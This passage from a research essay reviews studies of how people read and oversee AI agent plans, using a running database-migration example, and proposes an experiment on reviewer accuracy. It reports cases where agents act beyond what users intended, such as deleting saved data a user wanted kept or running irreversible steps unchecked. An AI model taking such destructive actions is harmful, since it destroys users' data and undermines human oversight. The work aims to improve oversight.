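The readers looked for a starting point and then described the activities in the order they supposed they would happen, although the rules often required no such order. In the first study, four of the nine misread the precedence rule. Applied to the database move, this rule lets the agent delete the old database only after it has notified the users. These four readers would have taken it to mean that the agent must delete the database once it has notified the users. That reading would allow the agent to delete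 the database without ever notifying anyone.

In the second study, the participants had to produce sequences of their own:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give a sequence that breaks the rules | 62 of 64 |
| Give the shortest sequence that satisfies them | 27 of 32 |
| Give another sequence that satisfies them | 46 of 64 |

A reviewer who wants to know whether the rules permit something bad has to find a bad sequence that satisfies every rule. This is harder than finding a sequence that breaks the rules, which only has to violate one of them.

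Eight of the 18 errors in the last row came from forgetting a simple rule about how often an activity must occur. The participants understood such rules, since they answered every easy question about them correctly, but they lost track of the rules when they had to keep others in mind too.

Some consequences follow only from a combination of rules. Haisjackl and colleagues call these hidden dependencies. Suppose a reviewer of the database move writes three rules:

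- The agent may delete the old database only after notifying the users.
- After any deletion, the agent must notify the users.
- The agent must send exactly one notice.

Each rule is sensible, and the agent can follow any two of them and still delete the database. If it follows all three, it can never delete anything, because a deletion would need one notice before it and another after it.

In the first study, participants mentioned or found a hidden dependency in only 8 of 36 readings, and 5 of those 8 concerned the smallest model. In the second study, participants correctly answered 50 of 64 direct questions about hidden dependencies (78 percent). The choices were "true", "false" and "don't know", so someone guessing between the first two would have got about half right. These models had only 12 to 24 activities.

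A reader who overlooks a hidden dependency thinks the agent has more freedom than it does, and the agent may then get stuck, as it would under the three rules above. Seeing a restriction that isn't there is more dangerous, because a reviewer can unknowingly approve executions they believe the rules forbid. One model required a test immediately before each commit (the step that saves a change to the software) and allowed exactly one commit. Two participants concluded that the test could run only once, although the agent could have run it ten times. The study recorded only three such errors in 32 answers to the harder questions about how often an activity can occur.

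People who had read more rule-based models made fewer errors. Experience with flowcharts had no significant effect, though with sixteen participants the study could have missed one.

One possible cause of the errors is that arrows in Declare diagrams look like flowchart arrows but mean something else. Haisjackl and Zugal (2015) therefore tried writing the rules as text. Readers made more errors, took longer and found the work harder than with the diagrams. This result is discouraging for anyone who reviews agent plans, which are often text.

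### Plans from language-model agents

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to work with an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026 standards, and acted in a simulation. It wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

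Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could only watch. The rating is the researchers' own, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Plan rating | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
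| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 percent of people trusted a flawed plan and 87 percent trusted a good one, so their trust was almost unrelated to the plan's quality. It also did not predict whether a plan would work. Trusting the credit-card plan was reasonable because it usually worked despite its flaw, but the currency plan never worked.

The currency plan put both trades into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it made one trade and skipped the other. Someone who reads the plan as ordinary English will find both trades in it, and will notice the flaw only if they remember this limit.

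The plan for a trip to Japan provides the best evidence here on open choices. It got the top rating, but one step was to select one of the suggested itineraries, and the agent usually picked one that didn't fit the request. The success rate rose from 6 to 23 percent when people could correct each action, so most of them still approved the wrong itinerary when the agent asked.

Editing raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 but lowered the ratings of all three good plans. About one in eight of the people who could edit the currency plan completed both trades. For the alarm task, success fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions. Over all six tasks, neither editing plans nor correcting actions consistently improved results. Doing both was also more work, and people who edited plans were less confident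 in them.

These participants were paid online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. An engineer whose own database is at stake would probably read more carefully. Newer agents also make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make people better at finding the remaining ones.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, taking part in the execution helped more consistently than editing the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision during execution for a different reason. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences in advance. Explicit constraints in a plan weaken this argument somewhat, because they let a reviewer check a set of sequences without listing them all. But plans in ordinary language often leave these constraints out.

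Reviewing an agent's actions is also hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display, a long list of actions with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which are choices the user left open and the agent settled. With the new display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, and more confidence without more accuracy may leave a reviewer worse off.

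### What a plan in ordinary language leaves open

Suppose the agent proposes to "back up, migrate, tidy up and let users know" for the database move, and displays this as a numbered list of four steps. The list fixes the order of all six pairs of steps. If "tidy up" includes deleting the old database, the work requires only three of those orderings. The backup must come before the migration and both must come before the tidying, but the agent could notify users at any point.

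The list therefore puts the steps in a stricter order than the work requires. It also puts the notice last, so users would hear about the move only after the deletion. The reviewer in earlier sections wanted to rule out that order.

The list leaves almost everything else open:

| Item | Objects it leaves open | Methods it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Back up | Which data, and where to keep the copy | All the data, or only recent changes |
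| Migrate | Which server | By file or directly, with or without a test |
| Tidy up | Temporary files, the old database, the backup, user accounts | Delete for good, or archive |
| Let users know | All staff, affected staff, customers | Email or intranet notice |

Even a few of these choices permit many versions of the plan. Suppose there are two places for the backup, three eligible servers, two ways to copy, a test or no test, two kinds of notice, and three things the agent might delete when tidying up (temporary files, the old database and the backup). If it deletes at least one of the three, the list permits 336 versions, all with the steps in the same order. In 48 of them, or one in seven, the agent skips the test and deletes both the old database and the backup, leaving the company with only an untested copy.

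A reviewer who checks only the order of the list will find nothing wrong with those 48 versions. The numbers make the plan look precise, but they concern the aspect that least needed fixing. The list leaves out the orderings that matter most. The test has to come before the deletion, but a reviewer can't notice this because both are hidden inside other items.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a similar case in which an agent cleaning up a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. They tested whether language models can spot such choices on a person's behalf. In one test, they deleted some conditions from detailed software specifications and asked the models which important behaviours the remaining text left open. For example, a missing rule on how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking.

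Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. Eight models saw only what happened before the objection and had to find the decision that the user should have checked. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even when the researchers first organised the evidence for them. A language model asked to search a plan for open choices will therefore probably miss some.

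Writing everything out also has drawbacks. One participant in He and colleagues' study complained that the plan was "far, far too detailed", and another left most plans alone because "they looked fine". It is probably better to spell out only the choices that matter and mark the rest as free. For the database move, the plan might read: "Copy the data to server 2 by either method. Test the copy. Email the users at any time before the deletion. Delete only the old database, and keep the backup." This is longer than the original line but still short enough to read, and it settles the choices that led to the 48 dangerous versions.

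### How agents settle the order

An agent that is free to choose an order may not choose at random. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) studied customer-service agents that had to look up records, such as a customer's orders, and could start with any of them. The researchers ran three models on 40 tasks, showing each model the list of records in its original order or reversed.

When the plan didn't name a record to start with, the models usually started near the top of the list. Reversing the list made them 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to start with the record that had originally been first. On retail tasks, one model went from starting with that record 97 percent of the time to never starting with it. When the plan did name a starting record, the models nearly always started with that one, regardless of the list's order.

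These were only lookups, so either order was safe. The study didn't test steps that change something. If agents behave the same way with such steps, a reviewer who approves the twelve sequences of the database move may get the same one every time, and a detail that isn't in the plan, such as the order in which a tool lists the steps, may determine which one. The reviewer may need only one sentence to specify the order, since single sentences that set a priority also had a strong effect in a separate part of the study.

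A rehearsal can't fully replace that sentence, because a model can make different choices when given the same plan and input twice. Li, Ning and Kong found that this happened in up to 18 percent of cases.

Some agents plan with a dependency graph, a partial-order plan whose steps are calls to software tools. An arrow between two calls means one must wait for the other, and calls without an arrow between them can run at the same time. LLMCompiler, for example, schedules an agent's calls in parallel. The graph fixes an order only where there is an arrow, so unlike a numbered list, it doesn't suggest an order that the task doesn't require.

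But it matters which rule produced the arrows. An obvious rule is to draw one whenever a call uses the result of another. In the database move, suppose creating the new database returns an address that the agent needs for both the copying and the test, and no other step uses an earlier step's result. The graph then has only two arrows, C ≺ M and C ≺ T.

This graph permits 240 sequences, but only the original twelve work. The other 228 fail or break a rule. Four steps don't wait for anything, so an agent that runs as much as possible in parallel would start the backup, the new database, the notice and the deletion all at once. The deletion doesn't wait because it needs only the name of the old database, which the agent knows from the start.

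The remaining orderings depend on what the steps do to the world, not on the results they return. An agent can add arrows for these too, but only if it knows about them, just as a planner needs a precondition that somebody wrote down. A reviewer of a dependency graph should therefore start with the steps that can't be undone and check what each has to wait for. In this graph, no arrow leads to the deletion, which is easy to see once someone looks for it.

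### An experiment that varies how much is open

None of these studies varied how much a plan leaves open and then counted the faults that reviewers found. Pichler and colleagues varied the notation, He and colleagues varied how much control people had, and Sun and colleagues removed details from specifications but tested language models instead of people. We therefore can't say whether people get worse at reviewing as a plan becomes more open, or by how much.

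An experiment could measure this by keeping the steps the same and changing only the constraints. One group would review single sequences, a second would review partial-order plans such as the one with twelve sequences, and a third would review plans that also leave methods open. All three groups would get the same description of what each step requires and does.

The researchers would plant faults and use a program to count the executions each one affects. Copying to the wrong server affects all 12 executions, whereas allowing a notice to come after the deletion affects only 2. A fault that affects only some executions is probably harder to find, because a reader who imagines one typical execution may miss it.

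In a test of reviewers, half the plans should have no faults, because a reviewer who rejects every plan also catches every fault. The useful score is the rate at which people reject flawed plans minus the rate at which they reject good ones. By that measure, the people in *Plan-Then-Execute* who could only watch scored about one percentage point. Reviewers who reject a plan should also have to write down an execution that the plan permits but they would refuse, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count.

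Each group could see its plans as numbered lists, diagrams or rules, after equal training in all three. Haisjackl and colleagues expect that having a program interpret the rules would help readers a lot. Another version of the study could test this by adding a program that picks out a few representative sequences, which is possible when many of the steps commute.

Researchers would need roughly 360 judgements of flawed plans at each level of openness to detect a drop in the share of faults found, from 70 to 60 percent. They would need more if each person reviews several plans, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. The participants should include people who approve such work in their jobs.

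A missed fault does less harm if it affects only a few of a plan's executions, so counting missed faults isn't enough. Suppose reviewers miss 40 percent of the faults in single-sequence plans and 80 percent of the faults that affect 2 of a plan's 12 sequences. If the agent picks a sequence at random, a flawed single-sequence plan leads to a bad run 40 percent of the time, and a flawed 12-sequence plan about 13 percent of the time. But if the agent always picks one of the two faulty sequences, the 13 percent rises to 80. Researchers would therefore have to run the approved plans with real agents and record which sequences they choose.
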